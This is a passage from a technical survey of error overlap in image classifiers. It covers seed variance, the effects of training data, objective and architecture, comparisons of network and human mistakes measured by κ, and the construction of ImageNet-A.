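Recent models show similarly small spreads on familiar test sets. For a method that adapts a vision-language model through its text prompts, *PETR* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds of 0.05 points on the ImageNet classes used for the adaptation and 0.11 on the other classes. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports results for two CLIP models, each trained three times. Their average scores over a broad collection of tests, including several ImageNet variants, had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.40 points. In *Adaptive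 Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), three versions of a recognition system varied by 0.12 to 0.38 points on a fixed split of ImageNet-R.

With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could be half the measured one or several times as large. None of these experiments compares which images the different seeds miss.

Similar models can also differ in how much the seed affects them. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained chest X-ray models with three new seeds and scored them by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect ranking of sick and healthy cases and 0.5 for guessing. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.001 or less for two models, but 0.014 for a third, CheXWorld. CheXWorld averaged 0.579 with the new seeds, compared with 0.616 with the original one.

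The largest differences between seeds come from judging whether two objects in a picture are identical, rather than from object recognition. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models for this task in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. A vision transformer trained on random squiggles was nearly perfect on new squiggles. Most seeds also reached nearly 100% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but one of the five did substantially worse on all three. The same happened to two of the five seeds of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters.

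All of these runs started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the training examples varied. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this order determines whether a model learns the general rule. That effect would be much larger than the small differences in quality between ImageNet runs. But five seeds are too few to establish how often this happens, and no other combination of model and training pictures had such a gap on all three unfamiliar test sets.

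Because pretraining is expensive, most experiments on large models vary only the fine-tuning seed and may therefore miss part of the variation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on text about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities within the same region and tested them on combinations of regions. The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed.

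To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to match the internal activity of a good one. After fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy on the new combinations rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs didn't help. The differences therefore lay in how the models represented the cities internally, and they didn't show in the models' outputs before fine-tuning. Nobody has shown an effect of this size for image classifiers.

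Other properties can vary between seeds even when ordinary accuracy doesn't. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in certified local robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the word error rates of six speech recognition runs differed by at most 0.04 points on familiar recordings but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

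### Seed variance in claims of superiority

If two methods differ by half a point, their order may depend on which seeds the researchers happened to use. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, propose including this uncertainty whenever researchers in medical imaging claim that one model beats another. They build on a framework that calls such a claim doubtful if the lower-scoring model has at least a 5% chance of being equally good or better. For models that outline structures in an image, they add the variance between seeds, δ², for each of the two models:

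$$SE^2_{\text{new}} = SE^2_{\text{test set}} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

SE, the standard error, measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Testing on more images shrinks the first term but not the other two. With a δ of one point for each model, even an unlimited test set would leave a standard error of 1.4 points, so a difference would have to exceed about 2.3 points to pass the 5% threshold. For classifiers, Sanchez and colleagues simulated the same uncertainty and found that with fewer than 300 test images, even a six-point difference in accuracy could be doubtful.

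Sanchez and colleagues' value for δ is probably too high for large test sets. They took it from studies with only 16 to 188 test images, where chance alone can cause a spread of this size. For example, the accuracy of a classifier that averages 80%, with a κ of 0.7 between seeds, would vary by about 2.2 points on 100 images even if every run were equally good. The usual standard error already includes this chance variation, so adding δ counts it twice. They acknowledge that the variation should shrink on larger test sets and that their estimates may then be too pessimistic.

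Jordan's estimator can correct this, because it isolates the part of the seed variance that more test images can't remove. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, δ would then be 0.034 points instead of the observed 0.118, and seeds would hardly affect a comparison on a very large test set of similar photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, δ would be 0.257 points, so two methods tested with one seed each would need to differ by about 0.6 points, however many sketches the researchers used.

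## How training data, objective and model family change the errors

Changing a network's random seed or switching to a similar architecture leaves most of its errors unchanged. Training it on a different set of images usually changes more of them. How much more depends on where the images come from and whether the network also learns from ImageNet's labels.

### From a new seed to a new dataset

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with other networks. From the smallest difference to the largest, these had a new random initialisation, new hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), a new architecture, a new "framework" (mainly a new training objective) or a new training dataset.

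The main comparison included only those of the 82 collected models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%. The ResNet-50 reached 76.5%. Without this limit, a much better network would disagree with the ResNet-50 simply by making fewer errors, and combining the two would help because one of them is better.

Disagreement between each pair of networks was measured by counting the photographs that exactly one of them classified correctly. If the errors were independent, these would make up about 36% of all photographs at these accuracies. The κ values below are calculated from the same counts.

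| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Models | Exactly one right | κ | Accuracy of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 1 | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.76 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Framework | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 | 79.7–83.4% |

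The groups' ranges overlap considerably. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet disagrees with the ResNet-50 on 14.7% of the photographs, more than either network in the framework group. A smaller vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger selection from the same collection, disagrees on only 12.5%. The large differences come from three models trained on pictures and text from the web: two versions of CLIP (16.9% and 21.4%) and ALIGN, a similar model from Google (23.0%).

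Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors as increasingly uncorrelated, but they are still related. The ResNet-50 and ALIGN miss about 6,300 of the same photographs in the 50,000-image validation set, compared with about 2,900 if their errors were independent. The κ between seeds can also be used to estimate how strongly per-image error rates correlate. If every network varied between seeds as much as the ResNet-50, the correlation would be about 0.93 between the ResNet-50 and the most similar architecture, and about 0.5 between the ResNet-50 and ALIGN.

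### What the combined models gain

The researchers combined two networks by rescaling each one's confidence to match how often it is right, then averaging their scores. When only one network is right, the more confident one usually decides the answer. Adding a second ResNet-50 to the first raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding ALIGN, which is slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 on its own, raised it by almost seven.

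Part of the reason is that ALIGN and the ResNet-50 disagree more often, so there are more errors to correct. But the accuracies also imply that the combination picks the right answer in roughly 80% of those disagreements, compared with roughly 60% for two ResNet-50s. Two ResNet-50s are about equally confident whichever of them is right. When only one of CLIP and the ResNet-50 classifies a photograph correctly, the correct model tends to be more confident.

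This specialisation depends partly on what the photograph shows. CLIP does better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural things, whereas a different architecture trained on ImageNet shows no such pattern. Knowing the pattern is of little practical use. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave each network more weight on its better subjects, accuracy rose from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 photographs.

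A combination can be right on a photograph that both members get wrong, for example if both rank the correct class second behind different wrong classes. This happened on 94 photographs for two ResNet-50s and 355 for the ResNet-50 and CLIP.

Adding a much weaker model can also improve accuracy. Combining a CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy with the ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. The CLIP model is right and the ResNet-50 wrong on about 7% of all the photographs, some 3,400. If their errors were unrelated, that share would be about 15%. The ResNet-50 also gets right most of the photographs that the CLIP model does. In a larger test, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started from a Big Transfer model with 82.9% accuracy and added only models below 78%, which raised the combined accuracy to 86.7%.

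### One architecture on two datasets

The comparison with ALIGN changes the data, the objective and the architecture at once. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports a cleaner test in its supplement. One ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet and another on Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings. The test compares the κ between these two models with the κ between the ordinary ResNet-50 and other architectures trained on ImageNet.

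| Compared with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Sketches | Stylized pictures | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S), same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

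On four of the five kinds of picture, changing the training data lowered κ more than switching to VGG-16 or the vision transformer did. The exception was silhouettes, where the values are nearly equal. With only 160 silhouettes, a gap of 0.04 is not meaningful. Both ResNet-50s may have had to rely on the outline because silhouettes have no surface texture, but they hardly agreed on edge drawings, which have no texture either.

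The proposed explanation is that the training data determine which cues predict the label. In ordinary photographs, both texture and shape help to identify an object. A network lowers its loss by using whichever cue it can learn, so if texture works, a ResNet, a VGG and a transformer will all learn it. They will then fail on the same pictures, those where the texture suggests the wrong label. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the training images, which breaks the link between texture and label, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape even if its architecture hasn't changed.

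The argument holds only for networks flexible enough to learn the same cues. BagNet-9 classifies a picture from patches nine pixels wide, so it can't recognise the overall shape of a large object whatever its training data. As the explanation predicts, BagNet-9's κ with the ResNet-50 is lower than the vision transformer's on every kind of picture, although only slightly on the shape–texture conflicts. On sketches and silhouettes it is also lower than the κ between the two ResNet-50s trained on different data, so an extreme architecture can change the errors more than a new dataset does.

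Unequal accuracy probably exaggerates some of these gaps. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet has an advantage on stylized test pictures. If it got 80% of them right and the ordinary ResNet-50 got only 40%, their κ could not exceed 0.29, even if the ResNet-50 also missed every picture the other network missed. All five test sets also consist of drawings or altered images, and repainting every training picture is a more drastic change than collecting new photographs. The test shows that training data can affect error overlap more than architecture does, but not by how much on natural photographs.

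### Is it the data or the objective?

CLIP and ALIGN learn by contrastive image-text training. Given a batch of captioned pictures, the network learns to match each picture to its own caption instead of the others. It can then classify a photograph "zero-shot", by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's labels. Both the training data and the objective differ from those of a ResNet-50, so either could explain the low error overlap with it.

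Changing the training objective but not the pictures seems to have little effect on which errors a network makes. Self-supervised networks learn from pictures without labels, and typically only a final classifier is trained with them. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that κ between self-supervised and ordinary networks is as high as κ within either group. SimCLR, the contrastive network in the ladder, fits this result. It learned from ImageNet's photographs, and its κ with the ResNet-50 is 0.65, well within the range for new architectures.

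The more accurate models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested include the reverse case, new data with the old objective. Big Transfer is also a ResNet trained on labels, but it learned from Google's labeled JFT collection before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its κ with the ResNet-50 is 0.51, compared with 0.66 for EfficientNet-B3, which has similar accuracy but learned only from ImageNet. These are single models that also differ in size, but the comparison suggests that the source of the data matters more than the choice between labels and captions.

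The same measurements point to an influence that the ladder doesn't isolate, which is whether a model ever learned from ImageNet's labels. Four of the models appear in two versions:

| Model | κ with the ResNet-50, after training on ImageNet's labels | κ without it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| CLIP-L | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ALIGN | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Big Transfer | 0.51 | 0.34 |

For CLIP and ALIGN, ImageNet training fitted only a final classifier, yet it brought their errors closer to the ResNet-50's. Differences in accuracy also affect overlap, but for CLIP-L and ALIGN they would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, because the versions without ImageNet training are the ones that match the ResNet-50's accuracy. Big Transfer was trained without captions or a contrastive objective, yet its errors overlap with the ResNet-50's as little as ALIGN's do.

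A likely reason is that classifiers trained on ImageNet all learn its annotators' labeling habits, and so make the same errors on near-identical classes. A zero-shot model relies on the class names instead, so it will make different errors where a name is ambiguous.

Relabeling the training photographs doesn't seem to change a network's behavior much. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs relabeled by CLIP did not gain much of CLIP's accuracy on altered images, though the experiment didn't measure how much its errors overlapped with those of other networks. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers still made similar judgments when they learned from different sets of labels or used different pretrained networks. That comparison counts matching answers without correcting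 for chance, so some of the similarity may reflect the classifiers' accuracy.

A more radical change is to use an image generator as the classifier, choosing the class name that best helps it reconstruct the picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) compares such models with ordinary classifiers on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The ordinary classifiers formed one cluster with similar errors, and the generators formed another that was closer to people. Only the shape counts as correct on these pictures, so the split may mainly reflect whether a model relies on shape or texture. The generators' training data also differ from ImageNet, so the comparison again cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

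### Vision-language models that ignore the picture

Many recent vision-language models pass the output of an image-processing network, the vision tower, to a language model, which answers questions in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Such a model can be wrong because it misidentifies what the image shows or because its language model barely uses the image.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much six such models depend on the relevant part of an image. A program located and blurred the object each question was about, and Zhang calculated how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. If they barely changed, the model was insensitive to that evidence. Models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and which of the three main test sets was used.

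The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The table shows the average rank correlation between two models' sensitivity scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical order.

| Test set | Same family (4 pairs) | Different families (11 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (is a named object in the picture?) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| MMVP (basic visual details) | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| HallusionBench (charts, figures and illusions) | 0.46 | 0.27 |

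Zhang attributes the similarity across families to a shared style of pretraining for the vision towers. All six models share that style, so comparing them can't test this explanation. The questions alone may explain the similarity, because blurring an object will make little difference to any model if the rest of the scene reveals the answer.

These correlations describe insensitivity to the picture, which does not always go with more errors. On POPE, one of the models, Qwen3-VL, was wrong on 10.5% of the questions where it was least sensitive to the picture and on none where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the questions where it was least sensitive and 25% where it was most sensitive.

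The evidence on shared errors is thinner. Zhang compared three pairs of models, two of which combined different families, and found that joint errors on POPE were most common where both models were insensitive. Zhang also found 11 questions that three models from two families all answered wrongly and confidently while hardly using the picture. One of the three had produced unusable text on 333 of the 500 POPE questions, which left far fewer to compare. Also, two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong necessarily give the same answer. Models from different families do share some confident errors, but the results include no κ to compare with the values for ImageNet classifiers.

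### Overlap when the inputs are damaged

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models on 273 questions that combine text, sound, and images or video. On intact inputs, the average Jaccard score between two models' errors was 0.17, and 17 questions were missed by at least ten models. Under the most harmful damage to text and images, the score rose to 0.42 and the number of such questions rose to 103. When the sound was damaged as well, the figures were 0.49 and 122.

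Jaccard scores rise with the error rate, but the higher error rate explains only part of this increase. Given the models' accuracies, unrelated errors would score about 0.15 on the intact questions, so the measured 0.17 is barely above chance. This damage raised the average error rate from 26% to around 35%, and somewhat higher in the worst conditions. Unrelated errors would reach 0.42 or 0.49 only if the models missed about 59% or 66% of the questions.

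Some of the rest comes from questions that the damage made unanswerable. People who checked the damaged versions for Kang and colleagues found the original answer still defensible for 88.5% of those with damaged text and images, and for 84.8% of those with all three damaged. Models will naturally fail together on the remaining questions, much as ImageNet classifiers do on mislabeled photographs.

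### Do errors converge as models improve?

Differences between model families may shrink over time if better models make more similar mistakes. The main evidence that they do comes from language models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated CAPA, their confidence-based measure of similarity, within each group. They compared only models from different developers so that a shared origin wouldn't inflate the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend.

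Confidence could explain some of the rise, since CAPA is low for models with low confidence even when their top answers agree. But Goel and colleagues found the same trend with other measures. The rise could also come partly from weak models guessing more, since random guesses have little in common. Errors would then become more similar as models stop guessing, even if the models don't develop the same weaknesses.

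Kim and colleagues estimated how much accuracy and shared origin each affect how often two models' wrong answers match. On one set of questions, covering 71 models, the wrong answers of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 14 percentage points more often than those of two average models. Having the same developer added only about 2 points. On another set, covering 349 models, accuracy added less (5 points) than having the same developer (7) or the same base architecture (8).

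Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. As two models improve, a growing share of their joint "errors" will be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the key. Guo found that wrong labels account for a larger share of better classifiers' errors on ImageNet. Image classifiers could therefore appear to grow more alike in their errors just because they make fewer real mistakes.

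The evidence on convergence is indirect for image classifiers. The most accurate models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested reach 88% to 90% on ImageNet, and the older, weaker ResNet-50 also misclassifies about three quarters or more of the photographs that each of them misclassifies. But this compares each strong model with ResNet-50, not with the other strong models, and the three most accurate models all used JFT pictures in training. A proper test would compare equally accurate models with one another at several levels of accuracy, use photographs with checked labels, and record which models share training data.

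Goel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the internal representations of vision models grew more alike as the models improved. But when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the ResNet-50's internal representations with those of six other networks, the similarity did not correlate well with how much their errors overlapped.

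## Whether classifiers and people fail on the same images

Comparing networks with people helps explain why networks fail on the same images. If people can't recognise the object either, the picture probably doesn't show enough of it. If people name it easily but every network misses it, the picture contains enough information, and the cause is more likely to be the training data or how networks learn. Most of the lesion images that both the five networks and most of the dermatologists got wrong probably don't show enough to identify the lesion.

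This reasoning is harder to apply to ImageNet. The collection contains few photographs that nobody can recognise, because human annotators had to confirm each label. Most people also can't tell 120 dog breeds apart, so experimenters usually offer only 16 broad categories. That leaves few mistakes to compare on ordinary photographs, so most of the evidence comes from altered images.

### Images shown for a fifth of a second

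Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the 16 categories. Ten people classified the same 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was slightly higher, 0.080, between a person and AlexNet, a much older and weaker network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

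However, the gap in accuracy alone rules out a high κ here. Only the shape counted as correct, and people named it far more often than ResNet-50 did. The table shows the highest κ that the average person and ResNet-50 could reach given their accuracies.

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape–texture conflicts | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edge drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
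| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

The measured 0.068 is more than half of the possible 0.12. It implies that people were right on roughly 90% of the pictures that ResNet-50 got right, compared with 78% of all the pictures. The few shapes that the network recognised were therefore easier than average for people too. The accuracy gap is the clearest sign of a difference between the network and people. ResNet-50, like other ImageNet networks, mostly names the texture, so networks share these failures with one another but not with people.

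Different training data can reduce this gap. When a ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 21% of the time. For a network trained on stylized pictures, the figure was 81%, and its κ with people was 0.195. Some of the increase in κ probably comes from this network's higher accuracy, which raises the maximum possible κ.

On plain photographs, people were about as accurate as the networks, so unequal accuracy hardly limits κ, but errors were rare and only two people took part. On these photographs, κ between networks and people fell as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose. κ rose with ImageNet accuracy on silhouettes and showed no trend on the other two kinds of image.

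The fall on photographs is weak evidence that better networks fail less like people, because the 32 comparisons include only two people, each appearing in 16.

### Do larger training sets make errors more human?

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extends the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Each picture again appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. The averages below leave out the mildest version of each graded alteration, so they do not cover unaltered photographs.

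| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Raw agreement with people | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.60 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.67 | 0.208 |
| Big Transfer (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67% | 0.73 | 0.252 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.76 | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.76 | 0.169 |

Noisy Student, which learned partly from labels predicted by another network, had the highest accuracy and the highest raw agreement with people of all 52 models. But its κ was almost as low as AlexNet's, which suggests that it agreed with people mainly because it was usually right.

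Among the 52 models, those trained on more than the standard ImageNet set tended to have a higher κ with people. Vision transformers also had a slightly higher κ than convolutional networks. These factors, together with the training objective, explained about half of the variation in κ between models.

A change in training can also make a model's errors more like people's without improving its accuracy. Five of the models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Between the versions with the least and the most adversarial training, κ with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240, while accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. Versions with more adversarial training also relied more on shape.

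Whether more accurate models made errors more like people's depended on the kind of image. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape–texture conflicts and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the models, and κ with people closely tracked a model's accuracy. On the other 12 kinds, many models were more accurate than people, and the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's.

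The limit on κ may account for part of this split, because the maximum κ is higher when a model's accuracy is closer to people's. Improving a model narrows the accuracy gap where people are more accurate, but widens it where the model is already more accurate. Some of the split would therefore appear even if the models' ranking of easy and hard pictures never changed.

On sketches, the errors of a few models trained on very large datasets, including CLIP, resembled people's errors more than they resembled those of standard networks. The same caution applies here, because CLIP is also much more accurate on sketches than standard networks are, and this difference in accuracy lowers its κ with them.

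### Which differences survive a re-analysis

Small samples also make the results less certain. Typically only four to six people saw the same images, and each level of an alteration contained between 160 and 640 images. Klein and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for all 52 models 10,000 times on randomly redrawn answers to obtain confidence intervals.

People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, by a κ of roughly 0.2. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data can't separate adjacent models. The broad order was fairly stable, and the data can separate strong models from weak ones. The rank correlation between the original and redrawn orders (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order.

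Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour. CLIP again had the highest κ with people, but any of the top ten could have been second. They estimated the intervals for this ranking from simulated answers, because Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual responses.

Redrawing the answers accounts for sampling noise but not for unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model do, and that alone should make κ higher between people. In many test conditions, the difference in accuracy allowed only a very small κ. The gap of 0.2 is therefore statistically reliable, but it probably overstates how differently people and models rank the images by difficulty.

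### Sorting distortions by their difficulty for people

Averages over many distortions can hide further differences, because one distortion may barely trouble people while another makes the picture unrecognisable. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues reuse the data from the 52-model study but sort each level of each distortion by how far it lowers people's accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{plain}}}{s_{\text{plain}}}$$

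l̄ is people's average accuracy after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. s is the spread between people on undistorted images. A Δ of −3 means the distortion lowers the average by three times that spread. The scores fell into four groups, from nearly undistorted images to images on which people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group because agreement between guesses is meaningless.

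They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people in the same condition. They measured agreement as the average of κ and misclassification agreement, which also takes the wrong labels into account.

- Under mild distortion, vision-language models such as CLIP and convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did.
- Under strong distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers erred more like people than convolutional networks did. On heavily blurred or noisy images, the κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero.

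No model came close to the agreement among people in either group. Under mild distortion, however, several models matched people's wrong labels nearly as often as people matched one another's. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly degraded picture can contain a "false lead" that draws most observers to the same wrong answer. These failures seem to depend more on the image than on the observer. Under stronger distortion, people's errors became less alike.

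The reversal between transformers and convolutional networks is harder to interpret. The sorting groups distortions that are similarly difficult for people, but people and models can still differ in accuracy within a group. Transformers were often very accurate under mild distortion, and convolutional networks did poorly under strong blur, which may have limited how high κ could be for each family in the group where it ranked last. The families also differ in training data, so the ranking can't be attributed to architecture alone.

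### Models that are more accurate than people

Blur and noise are common in pictures from the web, so models trained on such pictures may already have seen the usual test distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six very artificial distortions, such as covering ImageNet photographs with small stickers or geometric shapes, or rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the earlier experiments.

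| | All distortions | Mosaic | Stickers | Brightness checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47% | 51% | 29% | 53% |
| Best person | 55% | 58% | 36% | 63% |
| EVA-G, the most accurate model | 68% | 49% | 53% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 43% | 37% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 28% | 7% | 23% |

κ between the models and people reached only about 0.4. Li and colleagues infer that the best models outperform people by using different cues. On the strongest sticker images, for instance, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still name it. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use what remains of the background. A model that does so will succeed on pictures where people see nothing useful, and it may fail where the background is misleading.

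The κ values alone don't establish whether classifiers and people fail on the same images. Each participant saw different images, so there is no κ between people for comparison. Given their overall accuracies, EVA-G and the average person could reach a κ of at most about 0.60, and 0.4 is a substantial part of that. But the comparison pools weak and strong distortions. People and models both do worse on strongly distorted images, which raises κ even if they find different photographs hard at any given strength.

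### The direction of mistakes

κ also ignores which category people and networks choose by mistake. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined whether mistakes run mainly in one direction. If a network calls 20% of cats dogs but only 6% of dogs cats, the pair has an asymmetry of 14 percentage points. They compared people and convolutional networks on 16 categories of photograph under 12 kinds of alteration.

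People mistook one category for the other more often than the reverse in 71% of category pairs, compared with 54% for networks. But these asymmetries were smaller for people, averaging 4 points, compared with 14 for networks. Networks tended to assign images from many categories to a few labels, while people spread their mistakes more evenly. The difficulty of individual photographs can't fully explain a consistent asymmetry, because equally hard photographs of cats and dogs should produce errors in both directions.

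Training on distorted images reduced the networks' asymmetry, but the pattern still differed from people's. Two groups of networks trained this way had average asymmetries of 3.0 and 2.5 points, slightly below the human value. But they showed an asymmetry in only 50% and 58% of pairs, so their mistakes were still concentrated on fewer pairs than people's were.

The share of asymmetric pairs is an unreliable measure because Caglar and colleagues counted practically any difference between the two directions as an asymmetry. A single mistake can make a pair asymmetric, so the share depends on how many answers and errors each comparison contains. The strength of the asymmetry is also unreliable when there are few answers, because one mistake then makes a large percentage difference. The results also concern categories, not individual images.

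### More time to look

People who see a picture for only 200 milliseconds may fail to recognise it, even if they would after a longer look. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* acknowledges that people might be more accurate with more time. Short displays make the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture in a single pass, but they can't show whether the picture contains enough information for a person to recognise it.

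In *Humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, given enough time* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues varied how long people saw images of objects in unusual poses. With enough time, people recognised the objects better than most of the networks did. When the images were shown only briefly, people's accuracy fell to about the networks' level, but their errors still differed from the networks'. Many of the networks' failures therefore can't be due to information missing from the image, since people can recognise the object in it if they look for longer. Klein and colleagues note that this study reports no confidence intervals for κ, so small differences between κ values may be noise.

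Viewing time can also measure a photograph's difficulty without relying on any network. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, flashed photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet for different lengths of time to find how long people needed to recognise the object. People recognised most photographs after a brief flash. Models were less accurate on the ones that people recognised only when given longer.

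This is more relevant to natural photographs than the results on silhouettes or stickers. It suggests that people and models find some of the same unaltered photographs hard, but that people can often recognize them if given more time. Researchers who allowed unlimited viewing time would miss this similarity, because people would make almost no errors. With a 200-millisecond limit, they could mistake a photograph that people need more time to recognize for one that doesn't show enough of the object to identify it.

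### Predicting failures without sharing them

People can also recognise what is difficult for a network without finding it difficult themselves. Meding and colleagues showed people with no machine learning experience pairs of ImageNet photographs, one that all their networks had classified correctly and one that all had misclassified. Asked to pick the photograph that was easier for a network, participants were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from 72% to 89%.

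This result is compatible with a low κ between people and networks, because predicting an error and making it are different tasks. Someone can find the ox in a cluttered farmyard and still expect a classifier to mislabel it because of the clutter. Suppose a network misses 200 of 1,000 photographs. A person who names all 1,000 objects correctly and predicts all 200 failures would still have a κ of 0 with the network, because the person makes no errors that could overlap with the network's.

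The participants also tended to misjudge the same pairs (the average κ between two people's right and wrong predictions was 0.59), so they seem to have relied on similar signs of difficulty. Clutter and odd viewpoints are likely candidates, since the networks did worse on photographs that other participants described in those terms. Even people who have never seen a network's answers can therefore see some of what makes a photograph hard for networks.

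The 81.4% applies only to pairs of one photograph that every network got right and one that every network got wrong. Meding and colleagues didn't ask for predictions about photographs on which networks disagree. People would probably do worse on those, because whether a network misses such a photograph depends partly on the random seed.

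## Hard photographs and adversarial perturbations compared in their transfer between models

An accurate classifier can be fooled by an ordinary photograph that happens to be hard for it, or by a photograph with an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation is a small change computed from the classifier's gradients, which describe how its loss responds to each pixel. Either kind of input transfers if it also fools another model. ImageNet-A is the best-known test of whether hard photographs transfer.

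### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, so that any mistake would be glaring, such as labeling a Persian cat as a candle. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged with those classes, mainly from Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist.

Hendrycks and colleagues then filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50s. One was fine-tuned on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet network that could choose only among those 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. They discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

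Some mistakes were very common among the remaining photographs, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 examples of each confusion between two classes. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 remained after the cap, and the students kept 80. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished set correctly.

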